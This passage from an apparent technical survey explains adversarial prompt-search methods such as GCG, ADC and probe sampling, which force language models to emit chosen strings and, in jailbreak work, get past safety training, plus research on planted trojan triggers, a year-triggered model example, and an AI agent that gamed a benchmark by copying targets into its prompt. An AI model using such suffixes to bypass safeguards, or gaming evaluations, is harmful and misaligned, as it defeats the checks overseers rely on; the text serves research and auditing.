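where the first sum runs over the prompt and the second over the output. A strange combination of tokens can't exploit this score, because it ignores combinations altogether. It is also cheap, since a table of token scores is enough to compute φ exactly for every candidate. But it can't take account of word order or negation, so "I am never rude" and "I am always rude" might score much the same.

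The language task used the same kind of score, with a model that estimates which of 176 languages a word belongs to. GPT-2 continued "lieu latitude faire" with "to the people" and "bis albeit" with "the most common". However, "latitude" is also an English word, and "albeit" isn't German. Another supposedly German prompt, "von dem tore Derich", led to "from the ground and". "Tore" is German for gates or goals, but it is also the past tense of "tear", which goes well with "from the ground". The word-level score therefore has its own loopholes, although a person can spot them by reading the results.

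Jones and colleagues argue that false positives do less harm in an audit than in a filter that blocks a model's replies, provided the audit also finds real failures. That condition can easily fail when an optimizer runs the search, because it maximizes the classifier's score whether or not the failures are real. If the classifier's mistakes are easier to reach than real failures, the search may return nothing but mistakes. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary text can therefore be a bad objective.

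In a search for Edgar, ARCA could let us target any reply that sounds grumpy rather than the exact sentence "I hate mornings", which is closer to what we mean by a persona. But a word-level score might reward a reply that only repeats "ugh" and "hate", and a neural grumpiness classifier might fail in the same way as the toxicity classifiers.

A small test also suggests that a prompt can produce the same kind of output in another model without producing the same words. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-3, a much larger model than GPT-2, 100 prompts that had made GPT-2 produce a two-token toxic comment. GPT-3 wrote the same comment for 4% of them, but 21% of its outputs were toxic. Many prompts from the GPT-2 experiment were themselves insulting, though, so GPT-3 may simply have continued in the same tone.

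### What ARCA can't establish

Jones and colleagues leave unresolved how to certify that a model does not have a given failure. A working prompt may exist even if ARCA finds nothing. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) showed this on a slightly different task in *GPT, But Backwards*. They tested whether several search methods could recover a hidden prompt from the full set of next-token probabilities that a very small model had computed from it. The hidden prompts were random sequences of one to ten tokens, so a solution always existed. ARCA recovered 10.1% of them and GCG 11.8%. The new method, SODA, recovered 79.5% with similar computing time, so a better search could have found most of the prompts ARCA missed.

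Another approach is to estimate how likely a failure is without having to find one. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines this task for inputs drawn from a known distribution, when the failure is too rare to appear in a sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), whose first author also led the work on ARCA, makes forecasts from small tests. For each test query, the researchers measure the probability that the model shows the behavior, even if it is tiny. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to many more queries.

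The forecasts used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They depend on which queries are in the test and assume that later queries come from the same distribution. A suffix search looks for inputs that ordinary users would never send, so it could still succeed when the forecast is low.

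The ARCA paper also leaves open how to audit for failures that a single prompt-output pair can't express. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies one such failure, in which a model gives a correct answer and then says "I made a mistake" when the user objects. ARCA could search for a prompt that produces those four words, but they are a failure only if the earlier answer was right. Huang and colleagues instead trained a second model to write the user's messages, rewarding it when the whole conversation showed the failure.

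A persona has the same problem, because it has to last across replies. ARCA's φ could measure how grumpy Edgar is in his first reply, but it has no term for the second. A prompt that produced one grumpy reply and then the usual Assistant could score as well as one that kept Edgar grumpy for the rest of the conversation.

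## Why does Greedy Coordinate Gradient reach longer targets, and what has improved on it?

ARCA was tested on toxic comments of up to three tokens, and it failed on most of the three-token ones. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and used it to force sentences that averaged 16 tokens. Little in GCG is new. Like AutoPrompt, it uses a gradient to propose token swaps and then tests some of them exactly, but it spreads the tests over the whole suffix.

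### One step of the search

Suppose we want a chat model to answer "What is your name?" with "My name is Edgar", and we allow ourselves a 20-token suffix after the question. The suffix starts as filler, such as a row of exclamation marks. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, each step goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the question, the suffix and the target string, and compute the gradient of the target loss at all 20 suffix positions. One backward pass through the model gives all of them.
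2. At each position, keep the 256 tokens that the first-order approximation ranks highest.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random. Each draw picks a position and then one of the 256 tokens for that position, all with equal probability.
4. Run the model on the 512 new suffixes, each of which differs from the current one in a single token, and compute their exact losses.
5. Make the suffix with the lowest loss the current one.

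The search repeats this for 500 iterations. In step 5, GCG compares the 512 suffixes only with one another, not with the suffix they came from, so the loss can rise from one iteration to the next. This helps the search leave a suffix that no single swap improves, but as with PEZ, the last suffix may not be the best one found.

The candidate set contains 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and GCG tests a tenth of them at each step. Over 500 steps, that makes 256,000 evaluations, less than half of the about 640,000 it would take to find a single swap by exhaustive search.

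GCG tests a tenth of the candidates, so it has only about a 10% chance of drawing the best one, but a 63% chance of drawing at least one of the ten best and a 99% chance of drawing at least one of the fifty best. Over hundreds of steps, a fairly good swap each time may be enough. Cardoso and colleagues found that a token's gradient rank within the top thousand is a poor predictor of whether swapping it in will help, so drawing evenly from the 256 tokens also loses less than one might expect.

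Testing the candidates takes nearly all of the computation. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, note that finding the candidates takes one forward and one backward pass, while testing them takes 512 forward passes. On a single A100, a data-center graphics processor, they measured 8.9 seconds per step for Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta. At that rate, a full run of 500 steps would take about 74 minutes for one target string.

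### The difference from AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt chooses one position before each step and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG tests replacements at every position and chooses among them all. Zou and colleagues call this a "seemingly minor change". When they compared the two methods, they kept everything else the same, including the number of tests per step.

In a three-token suffix, the best available swap might change the loss by −0.1 at the first position, −0.9 at the second and +0.2 at the third. AutoPrompt picks a position before measuring these changes. If it picks one at random, it misses the large reduction two times out of three, and at the third position even the best swap raises the loss. GCG tests swaps across positions, so it will usually find a good one at the second position as long as it tests a few there.

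In exchange, GCG tests fewer swaps at each position. With 20 positions and 512 draws, it tests about 26 at each, whereas AutoPrompt tests its whole batch at one. GCG's approach helps if some positions can contribute much more than others at a given moment, which seems likely when a suffix is partly finished. Zou and colleagues didn't measure this, so the explanation is inferred from the two methods' results. They also suggested that a version of ARCA that considers all positions might do better still.

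### Forcing exact strings

For their exact-match test, Zou and colleagues used 100 sentences that safety training discourages chat models from writing. Strings in the full collection ranged from 3 to 44 tokens and averaged 16. The user message contained only the 20 optimized tokens, with no question. The researchers tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, another open chat model, and ran every method for 500 steps.

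| Method | Vicuna-7B, exact match | Loss | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |

GBDA and PEZ failed completely, which fits the concern that rounding to real tokens costs too much for an exact match.

GCG and AutoPrompt had the same budget, so the gap between them is good evidence that testing every position helps. The gap between these results and ARCA's is harder to interpret because the models and constraints differed. ARCA's prompts had at most eight tokens and could not share words with the output, while GCG's had 20 tokens and could use words from the target string. Even AutoPrompt succeeded on a quarter of the strings on Vicuna-7B, so part of the progress from three tokens to 16 came from easier conditions.

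The losses in the table show how probable the target strings were under the model. Zou and colleagues define the loss as a sum over the target tokens, but the reported figures look like averages per token. If GBDA's 5.0 on Llama-2-7B-Chat were a sum, a 16-token string would have a loss of only 0.31 per token, or a typical token probability of 0.73. We would then expect at least a few of the 100 strings to match, but none did. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also writes GCG's loss as a mean.

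If the losses are averages per token, GCG's loss of 0.1 on Vicuna-7B adds up to 1.6 over a 16-token string, so sampling from the model would produce the string with a probability of about 0.20. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a loss of 0.3 would add up to 4.8, which gives a probability of about 0.008. Greedy decoding can still produce such a string exactly, for instance if each of the 16 tokens has a probability of 0.74, because it picks the most likely token at each step.

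These figures are rough because the reported losses average over all the strings, including those where the search failed. If the 12% of failures on Vicuna-7B had a mean loss of 0.5, the successes would average 0.045, and a 16-token string at that loss has a probability of almost one half. But on either calculation, a greedy match doesn't make the string the model's usual answer. Someone who tested the suffix in a chat product that samples its replies might rarely see the string.

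### One suffix for several prompts and models

A suffix that makes the model say "My name is Edgar" after one question may fail after another. Zou and colleagues therefore also describe a version that optimizes one suffix for several prompts at once. For a suffix s and prompts x₁ to xₘ, each with its own target string, it minimizes

L(s) = L₁(x₁, s) + L₂(x₂, s) + … + Lₘ(xₘ, s)

At each step, GCG computes a gradient for every prompt, scales down any gradient with a norm above 1, and adds them up. It uses the sum to choose 256 candidate tokens at each position. It then draws swaps from these candidates, tests each swap on all the prompts, and keeps the one with the lowest total loss.

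Limiting the gradients stops one prompt from dominating the candidate set, but it doesn't affect the final choice, which uses the losses themselves. Here is an invented case with two questions about the model's name:

| | Loss on "What is your name?" | Loss on "Who am I talking to?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current suffix | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Swap A | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Swap B | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

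GCG chooses swap A. The total loss falls by 0.7, but the summed loss on the second question rises above 0.69, so greedy decoding may no longer produce the string for that question. The total can therefore fall even when the suffix has stopped working on one of the questions.

Zou and colleagues got better results by adding the prompts gradually. The search starts with one prompt and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the prompts so far. This also saves compute early on, because a step with all 25 of their prompts takes 512 × 25 = 12,800 evaluations for each model.

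The same sum can run over several models if the search uses one-hot gradients rather than embedding gradients. A one-hot gradient has one entry per vocabulary token, so models with the same vocabulary have gradients of the same length whose entries refer to the same tokens. Embeddings differ between models in length and in what their entries mean.

With this version, Zou and colleagues found suffixes that weakened the safety training of several chat models, including commercial ones not used in the search. They also tracked how well a suffix transferred to other models during a search on four open models. In the first half of the run, the loss dropped steeply and success on other models rose. After that, the loss leveled off and success on other models declined. They see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the later swaps exploited details of the four models that other models didn't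 share.

The suffix with the lowest loss was therefore not the most general one. A search for Edgar could have the same problem with questions. To find a suffix that works on new questions, we should test candidates on some new questions during the search and keep the one that does best on them, even if its loss on the original questions is higher.

### Changing how the gradient ranks swaps

Most of GCG's successors come from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. These optimizers still solve the general problem of making a target string likely, and most change one part of GCG.

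Li, Guo and colleagues tried to get a better ranking from the gradient. Each block in a language model turns the vector z it receives into z + R(z), where R is the block's own computation. The gradient flows back along two routes, one through the unchanged copy of z and one through R. Li and colleagues found that the two contributions partly opposed each other in most blocks, so they multiplied the one through R by 0.5.

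On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of exact matches rose from 54% with plain GCG to 72%. Scaling down the other route instead reduced it to zero. Combining the first technique with a second, which takes a guiding direction from the activations in an earlier search, raised the share to 87%. The targets in this test were openings of replies, so these figures aren't comparable with the 57% in the table above.

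The deliberately altered gradient works better than the correct one because the correct one is reliable only for changes much smaller than a token swap. Li and colleagues tested which route matters when a whole token changes. They altered one token of a prompt, recorded the activations, and inserted them into a run on the original prompt, one route at a time. The loss changed much more when they inserted the activations from the direct route. This supports their explanation, although it doesn't measure how well the altered gradient predicts the effect of each swap.

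Another change is momentum, which *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) adds to GCG. The search ranks swaps with a running average of the gradients from previous steps:

mₜ = μ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ) gₜ

If μ is 0.4, the latest gradient has a weight of 0.6, the one before it 0.24, and the one before that 0.096. Every swap changes the suffix and therefore the gradient, so a token that looks good over several steps may be a safer choice than one that looks good only at the current step. ARCA averages gradients for a similar reason, but over random tokens at one position. The gain from momentum was small in this study, where the better settings of μ reduced the average number of steps to success on Vicuna-7B from 12.62 to 12.46.

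*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) gave 14 optimizers the same amount of compute and ranked them by how low each got the target loss, again with openings of replies as targets. PAL, a variant that changes how GCG samples its candidates, had the best average rank, at about 3. GCG with momentum averaged about 3.5, and GCG about 4.5.

They also ran PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. This version ranked about fifth, roughly level with GCG, so a search can get quite far by testing arbitrary swaps and keeping the best. The gradient still helped, since PAL itself ranked about two places higher than the random version, more than the 1.48 that their statistical test required for a significant difference.

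### Making the tests cheaper

The 512 tests take up most of the time, so Zhao and colleagues use a much smaller model for most of them. Their method, probe sampling, computes the loss of all 512 suffixes with GPT-2 while the large model computes the loss of a small random sample. It then compares how the two models rank that sample. The more closely the rankings agree, the fewer suffixes it passes on to the large model.

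The large model tests (1 − α) × 512/R suffixes, where R is a fixed setting and α measures the agreement between the two rankings. The value of α is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. With R at 8, the large model tests 32 suffixes when α is 0.5 and about six when it is 0.9.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this cut the time per step from 8.9 to 2.2 seconds. Exact matches also rose from 57% to 69% on the same kind of strings that Zou and colleagues used, even though a less thorough search would be expected to do slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the noise helps the search escape dead ends, as it can in model training, but they didn't test this directly.

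*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) keeps GCG's exact tests but replaces the backward pass with a learned predictor, which estimates the gradient from activations the model has already computed. With 512 tests per step, one backward pass is a small share of the total computation, so the saving should matter mainly for searches that test far fewer candidates.

### Starting from mixtures of tokens

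GBDA and PEZ failed on exact strings, but Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, made a related approach work. Their method, ADC, optimizes a mixture of token embeddings at each suffix position, as GBDA does, but the number of tokens allowed in each mixture shrinks as the search gets closer to the target. That number is

S = e^w

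where w counts the target tokens that the model currently gets wrong. Take a 16-token target and a vocabulary of 32,000. With all 16 tokens wrong, S is almost nine million, more than the whole vocabulary, so there is no limit. With five wrong, each position may mix about 148 tokens, and with three wrong, about 20. With one wrong, S is 2.7, so ADC lets 14 of the 20 positions mix three tokens and the other six mix two. When the model gets every token right, S is 1 and each position holds a single real token.

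ADC shrinks the mixtures only as the predictions improve, which should keep the loss from jumping at the end. A fixed schedule could shrink them before the search has found anything useful. ADC also runs 16 searches from different random starting points, because any one of them may get stuck.

| Exact match on 574 strings | GCG | ADC | ADC, then GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
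| Vicuna-7B (version 1.5) | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

The last column shows a hybrid that runs ADC from eight starting points and, if that fails, uses GCG to improve the best result for 100 steps. The hybrid needed at most two thirds of GCG's compute. Hu and colleagues had noticed that ADC slows down once the loss is low, because it takes large steps throughout. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ADC alone did worse than GCG, but it evidently gave GCG a much better starting point than a row of filler tokens.

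### Restarts and random sampling

GCG follows one suffix from beginning to end, so an unlucky early choice can affect the whole run. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) divides the budget among many short searches and continues only the most promising ones.

*BayesPO* (2026) and *BayesPrompt* (2026), both from the summer of 2026, aim for prompts that people can read. They add a term to the target loss for how unlikely the prompt itself is as text:

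E(x) = −log p(target | x) − log p(x)

The second term penalizes gibberish. Both methods then use Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample prompts, favoring those with low E. At each step, the method proposes a change to the current prompt. It usually accepts a change that lowers E and sometimes accepts one that raises it, which lets the search move past a prompt that no single swap would improve.

*BayesPO* uses the gradient to propose changes and replaces only one token at a time, because larger changes were often rejected. It also runs several searches in parallel, some of which accept bad replacements more readily than others, and lets them exchange prompts. A readable prompt is easier to learn from than a string of fragments. But the extra term that favors readable prompts also steers the search away from some prompts that would make the target string more likely, so these methods are somewhat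 less able to force it.

### Random targets as a common test

These studies are hard to compare because each uses its own targets and settings. Even plain GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat matched 57% of the strings in one study and 41.3% in another. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 published methods under the same conditions. Each method searches for a 15-token suffix, with no question before it, that makes the model output ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Every method gets the same compute, enough for at most about 290,000 evaluations of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is slightly more than a standard GCG run uses.

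A random target might begin with "spoon", "Tuesday" and "47". No model is likely to write such a sequence, so a method can't benefit from a target that was already fairly probable. Panfilov and colleagues also removed the parts of each method that serve only to get past safety training.

The paper defines the loss as a sum over target tokens in one place and as a mean in another, but its results fit only the mean. Qwen-2.5-7B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all the same probability would have a loss of about 12 per token. The weakest methods scored between 11 and 18 on this model. If those scores were sums over ten tokens, even these methods would have raised the probability of a typical target token to at least 0.16.

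The best published method on Qwen-2.5-7B was Li and colleagues' gradient scaling, which had a loss of 4.02 on targets not used to develop or tune the methods. An automatic search for better settings lowered the loss to 2.45. An AI agent then designed a method that reached 0.26.

| Method on Qwen-2.5-7B | Mean loss per token | Typical probability of a target token | Probability of the ten-token string |
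|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient scaling, as published | 4.02 | 0.018 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Gradient scaling, tuned | 2.45 | 0.086 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Designed by an AI agent | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

The last two columns are calculated from the average loss, so individual targets may have come out much better or worse. Still, the best published method was far from forcing a typical ten-token target, even though GCG had forced most of the longer strings on Vicuna-7B. The models and suffix lengths differ, but the kind of target probably matters more. Every token in a random sequence is as hard to force as the first, whereas each token in an ordinary sentence makes the next ones easier to predict, so the suffix mainly has to get the model started and past a few uncertain points. Much of GCG's success with longer targets therefore comes from how predictable those targets are.

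The table compares the average results of the methods discussed so far over five models. Llama-3-8B has its own column because the agent never used it during development.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mean of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 7.55 | 6.66 | 9.24 |
| ARCA | 9.51 | 8.72 | 7.11 |
| ADC | 6.63 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| GCG | 4.15 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| Probe sampling | 4.12 | 2.96 | 4.10 |
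| GCG with momentum | 3.42 | 3.17 | 3.85 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| Gradient scaling | 3.41 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| Designed by an AI agent | 4.49 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

GCG also does much better than AutoPrompt on random targets. Gradients remain useful there too, as all four gradient-free methods in the benchmark averaged above 10. But the ranking of methods differs between comparisons. GCG++ did worse than plain GCG in this benchmark, although it comes from the same research as PAL, which won Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison.

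Plain GCG with better settings did almost as well as the best published successor. When a new method beats GCG's default settings, much of its lead may therefore come from tuning, and Panfilov and colleagues urge researchers to tune the old methods too before claiming an advance. However, settings tuned on one model can do worse on others. Panfilov and colleagues chose the settings on Qwen-2.5-7B, and for ADC this lowered the loss on that model but raised the average loss over all five models from 4.47 to 6.03.

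The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote search algorithms rather than suffixes. It had the code and results of all 33 methods. In each round it programmed a new variant, ran it on a few random targets and used the loss to decide what to try next. After about 80 rounds it had combined ADC's shrinking mixtures with a mild form of gradient scaling. A second agent, running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination and reached 0.24. A third, on GPT-5.5, found a shortcut by starting from a copy of the target string, and Panfilov and colleagues left that variant out of the main comparison.

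Panfilov and colleagues saw mostly new combinations of old ideas in the agents' work. The agents depended heavily on earlier methods. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on its targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection of published methods.

The agent's method had the best average, but on Llama-2-7B it did worse than plain GCG and much worse than tuned GCG, even though the agent had spent more than 40 of its rounds on that model. Someone who ran only the agent's method would have overestimated how hard it is to force random strings on Llama-2-7B.

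## What does it show when a search succeeds or fails?

A search can make a chat model write something it would practically never write otherwise. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) chose a sequence of random numbers as the target for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Post-training had taught the model to open its replies by agreeing or refusing to help, so the sequence had a probability of about 0%. Using GCG to optimize 256 tokens in the user's message raised the probability to about 100%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 behaved similarly.

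Geiping and colleagues scored each attack by sampling 50 replies and measuring how much of the target each one contained. A score of 100% means that the whole sequence appeared every time, which is a stronger result than a match under greedy decoding. Someone who tried a prompt with that score in a chat product that samples its replies would see the sequence too.

But the result shows only that such an input exists. The researchers picked the numbers at random, and another sequence would presumably have worked as well, so the result doesn't show that Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to recite these numbers. A search that forces "My name is Edgar" provides the same kind of evidence, even though that sentence sounds more like a fact about the model.

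### Copying the target

The simplest way to get a string out of a chat model is to put it in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. In the *Claudini* benchmark, the suffixes were five tokens longer than the random targets, so a suffix could contain the whole target. The agent running on GPT-5.5 found this shortcut within eight attempts. With it, the mean loss per token on new targets was 0.04, or a probability of about 0.67 for a ten-token string. The best method without the shortcut had a loss of 0.24, or a probability of about 0.09.

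The shortcut did not produce a better optimizer. In a second task, the methods had to force one fixed word from a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text, and the agent's shortcut method did worse than the best of the older methods with tuned settings.

A search can also produce a prompt that contains the target string even if the starting prompt didn't, because any change that makes the string more likely lowers the loss. When Geiping and colleagues optimized prompts to make several chat models output a fixed two-word phrase, many of the prompts ended up containing the phrase or a near misspelling of it. The ARCA experiments ruled out literal copying by not allowing the prompt to contain words from the output, but a prompt could in principle still describe the target, for instance by asking for a translation of it.

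### Found prompts and planted triggers

Sometimes we know which inputs normally produce an output, so we can check whether a search finds them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes one such test, the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. The organizers had fine-tuned a language model to respond to 1,000 trigger texts with 100 target strings, ten triggers for each target. Entrants received the model's weights, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of them to practice on. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

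The contest had two scores, both based on BLEU, a machine translation measure that runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many short word sequences two texts share. The forcing score measured how closely the model's output after a submitted trigger, under greedy decoding, matched the target string. Recall measured how closely the submitted triggers matched the planted ones, by averaging each planted trigger's BLEU score with its most similar submission. An entrant who found one of a target's ten triggers word for word, and nothing resembling the other nine, would have a recall of 0.1 for that target.

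The winning entry, which used GCG, found prompts that worked for almost every target, with a forcing score of 0.987, but its recall of the planted triggers was 0.167. Most other entrants also forced nearly all the targets. Sampling sentences similar to the practice triggers, without any search, would give a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 through accidental matches, so the winners had learned almost nothing about the planted triggers.

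Searches probably miss planted triggers partly because so many other prompts work. If only one in 10⁵⁰ of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token prompts forced a given target, there would still be about 10⁴⁰ working prompts, and only ten of them would be planted triggers. A search guided only by the target loss has no mechanism for favoring those ten.

The planted triggers were not the best prompts by this measure. In the development phase, optimizers that started from a planted trigger easily found a better prompt. The organizers tried to fix this for the test phase, where improving on a planted trigger took more steps but was often still possible. A stronger optimizer would therefore not have solved the problem, because it would have moved away from the planted trigger.

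Suppose developers had trained a model to adopt a persona named Edgar whenever a user mentions a broken coffee machine. A search for prompts that produce "My name is Edgar" would probably return a string of fragments that doesn't mention coffee. That string would produce the sentence, but it wouldn't tell us when ordinary users would encounter the persona. The contest is a hard case because the organizers chose which trigger went with which target, so the link could be arbitrary. A behavior that arises from many related prompts may be easier to trace, as when a search using ARCA found that "Florida governor" led GPT-2 to "Rick Scott".

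One team found a sign that the planted triggers had something in common. Starting from a known trigger for one target made the search for a different target much faster, even when the texts had no apparent connection. Fine-tuning may have made the model process its triggers in a similar way, but the team didn't establish what the similarity was.

### Prompts shorter than their outputs

One way to make success more informative is to limit how much the prompt can contribute. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, wanted to know which texts a model has memorized. They reject the test of whether any prompt produces the text, since the prompt could contain it. Instead they look for the shortest prompt that produces it exactly under greedy decoding, and define the adversarial compression ratio as

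ratio = tokens in the target / tokens in the shortest prompt

A training text counts as memorized if the ratio of its length to the prompt's length is above 1. For example, a 24-token quotation that a six-token prompt can produce has a ratio of 4.

This works because most strings can't be produced by a prompt shorter than themselves. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to one output, so a model can't have more outputs than prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many ten-token strings as there are shorter prompts. In any model with that vocabulary, shorter prompts can therefore produce at most about one in 50,000 ten-token strings. If we pick a ten-token quotation in advance and then find a shorter prompt that produces it, chance is a poor explanation.

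Schwarzschild and colleagues search for short prompts by running GCG repeatedly, starting with five tokens. If GCG succeeds, they try again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. The shortest working prompt they find may not be the shortest that exists, so the true ratio can be higher than the measured one.

The experiments used Pythia models, whose training data are public. The search found no shorter prompt for any of 100 random strings, but the counting argument already makes that result almost certain. Sentences from news articles published after the models' training were a better check. The counting argument doesn't rule out shorter prompts for these, because ordinary sentences are a tiny fraction of all possible strings, but the search still found none. By this test, the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorized almost half of the famous quotations. It had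 also memorized some Wikipedia sentences, mostly ones that appear many times on the internet.

The test can also detect text that a model has stored but no longer gives when asked. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model on questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of the answers. After 16 steps of training to forget, the model couldn't give any of those answers word for word when asked the questions, but prompts shorter than the answers still produced a considerable share of them.

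A high ratio doesn't always indicate memorization. "Count from 1 to 1000" is a short prompt with a very long output, but the model can work out the output from a rule. This is closer to what someone looking for a persona hopes to find. If three tokens led to 200 words of complaints about mornings, the prompt could not have spelled out the reply, so most of it would have to come from the model. "My name is Edgar" is so short that even a high ratio would reveal little, and even a long reply is only one example of the model's behavior.

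### Which outputs can short prompts reach?

The length of the prompt needed to force an output might also indicate how far that output is from what the model would normally write. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested this for single tokens in *What's the Magic Word?* Using a term from control theory, they call an output reachable if some prompt within a length limit makes the model produce it. They took Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens and searched for a prefix of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most probable one after the passage.

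| Target token | Share reached with up to ten tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | at least 97%, all models |
| The model's 75 most likely tokens | at least 85%, all models |
| Drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46%, Falcon-7B |

The search reached likely tokens more often than unlikely ones. But among the tokens it reached when it drew from the whole vocabulary, those the model had given very low probability didn't need noticeably longer prompts than the others. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. So the length of a successful prompt is a poor guide to how unusual the output was.

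These percentages are lower bounds, because a better search could reach more tokens. Bhargava and colleagues also prove that a single self-attention layer, the part of a model that passes information between tokens, can't reach some outputs. The layer's output depends partly on the fixed text and partly on the added tokens. If the fixed text pushes the output too far from the desired one, k added tokens can't make up the difference. The amount they can make up grows in proportion to k. A full model has many layers with other computations between them, so we can't use this result to identify words the model can't produce.

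The experiments cover only one output token at a time. A single token can never have a compression ratio above 1, since even the shortest prompt has one token. The tests therefore measure how easily a prompt can redirect the model, and they provide little evidence of what the model has stored or tends to do.

### How often would ordinary inputs produce the output?

A more direct measure of a tendency is the probability that an ordinary input leads to the output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study this in small models by estimating how often an input drawn from a fixed distribution makes a chosen token the most probable next one. Follow-up work uses tokens whose true probabilities lie between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, so a random sample of 10,000 inputs would usually contain none that lead to a given token.

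Their most successful approach was importance sampling, which uses a search but corrects for it. The search draws inputs from a different distribution, Q, that favors inputs likely to produce the token. Each success then counts in proportion to how natural the input is:

estimate = average of [1 if the input produces the token, otherwise 0] × D(input)/Q(input)

Suppose 20% of the inputs from Q produce the token, and these inputs are on average a million times less likely under D than under Q. The estimate is then 0.2 × 10⁻⁶, or one in five million. One version of the search uses gradients to swap tokens, much as GCG does. Its successes are informative because the correction gives a working prompt made of odd fragments a weight close to zero.

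For Edgar, D could be the messages that people send to a chat product. If the estimate for these messages were one in five million, a suffix that forces the sentence every time wouldn't change it. But the estimate depends on D, and Hilton (2025) warns in the talk *Low probability estimation* that a change in the inputs can make a rare failure much more common. The talk's example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failure rate on today's inputs could be close to zero and still be a poor guide to its behavior in that year.

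Chat products sample their replies, so ordinary inputs can also produce rare outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety tests focus on which inputs cause a failure and neglect the effect of sampling. If a model gave its name as Edgar once in a million replies, a product that sends a billion replies a day would give that name about 1,000 times a day without any suffix.

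For larger models, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30 Fewer Rollouts* describes measuring a behavior in an interpolated version of the model that shows it often, then extrapolating to the original. The method can work for anything that can be scored as pass or fail, including a whole conversation, so it could apply to a persona as well as a string. The extrapolation assumes a regular relationship that held in the experiments but may not hold elsewhere.

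### Can a long enough prompt bring out anything?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem that people often summarize in this way. In their framework, the model's distribution over texts is a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved component before any prompt. A prompt s changes this weight to

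αP₋(s) / [αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)]

so a text that is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊ shifts the model toward P₋. The same reasoning applies to Edgar and the Assistant, with Edgar as P₋. Suppose Edgar starts with a weight of one in 100 million, and each sentence in his voice multiplies the odds in his favor by e⁵, or about 148.

| Sentences in Edgar's voice | Edgar's weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000001 |
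| 2 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.999 |

The theorem turns this into a guarantee. A scoring function rates the behavior of each sentence from −1 to +1. The guarantee needs three conditions:

- P₋ has some weight α above zero.
- After any prompt whatsoever, the next sentence from P₋ has an average score of at most γ, a negative number.
- However long the text gets, each further sentence from P₋ favors P₋ over P₊ by at least β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

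For any small ε, there is then a prompt after which the whole model's next sentence has an average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

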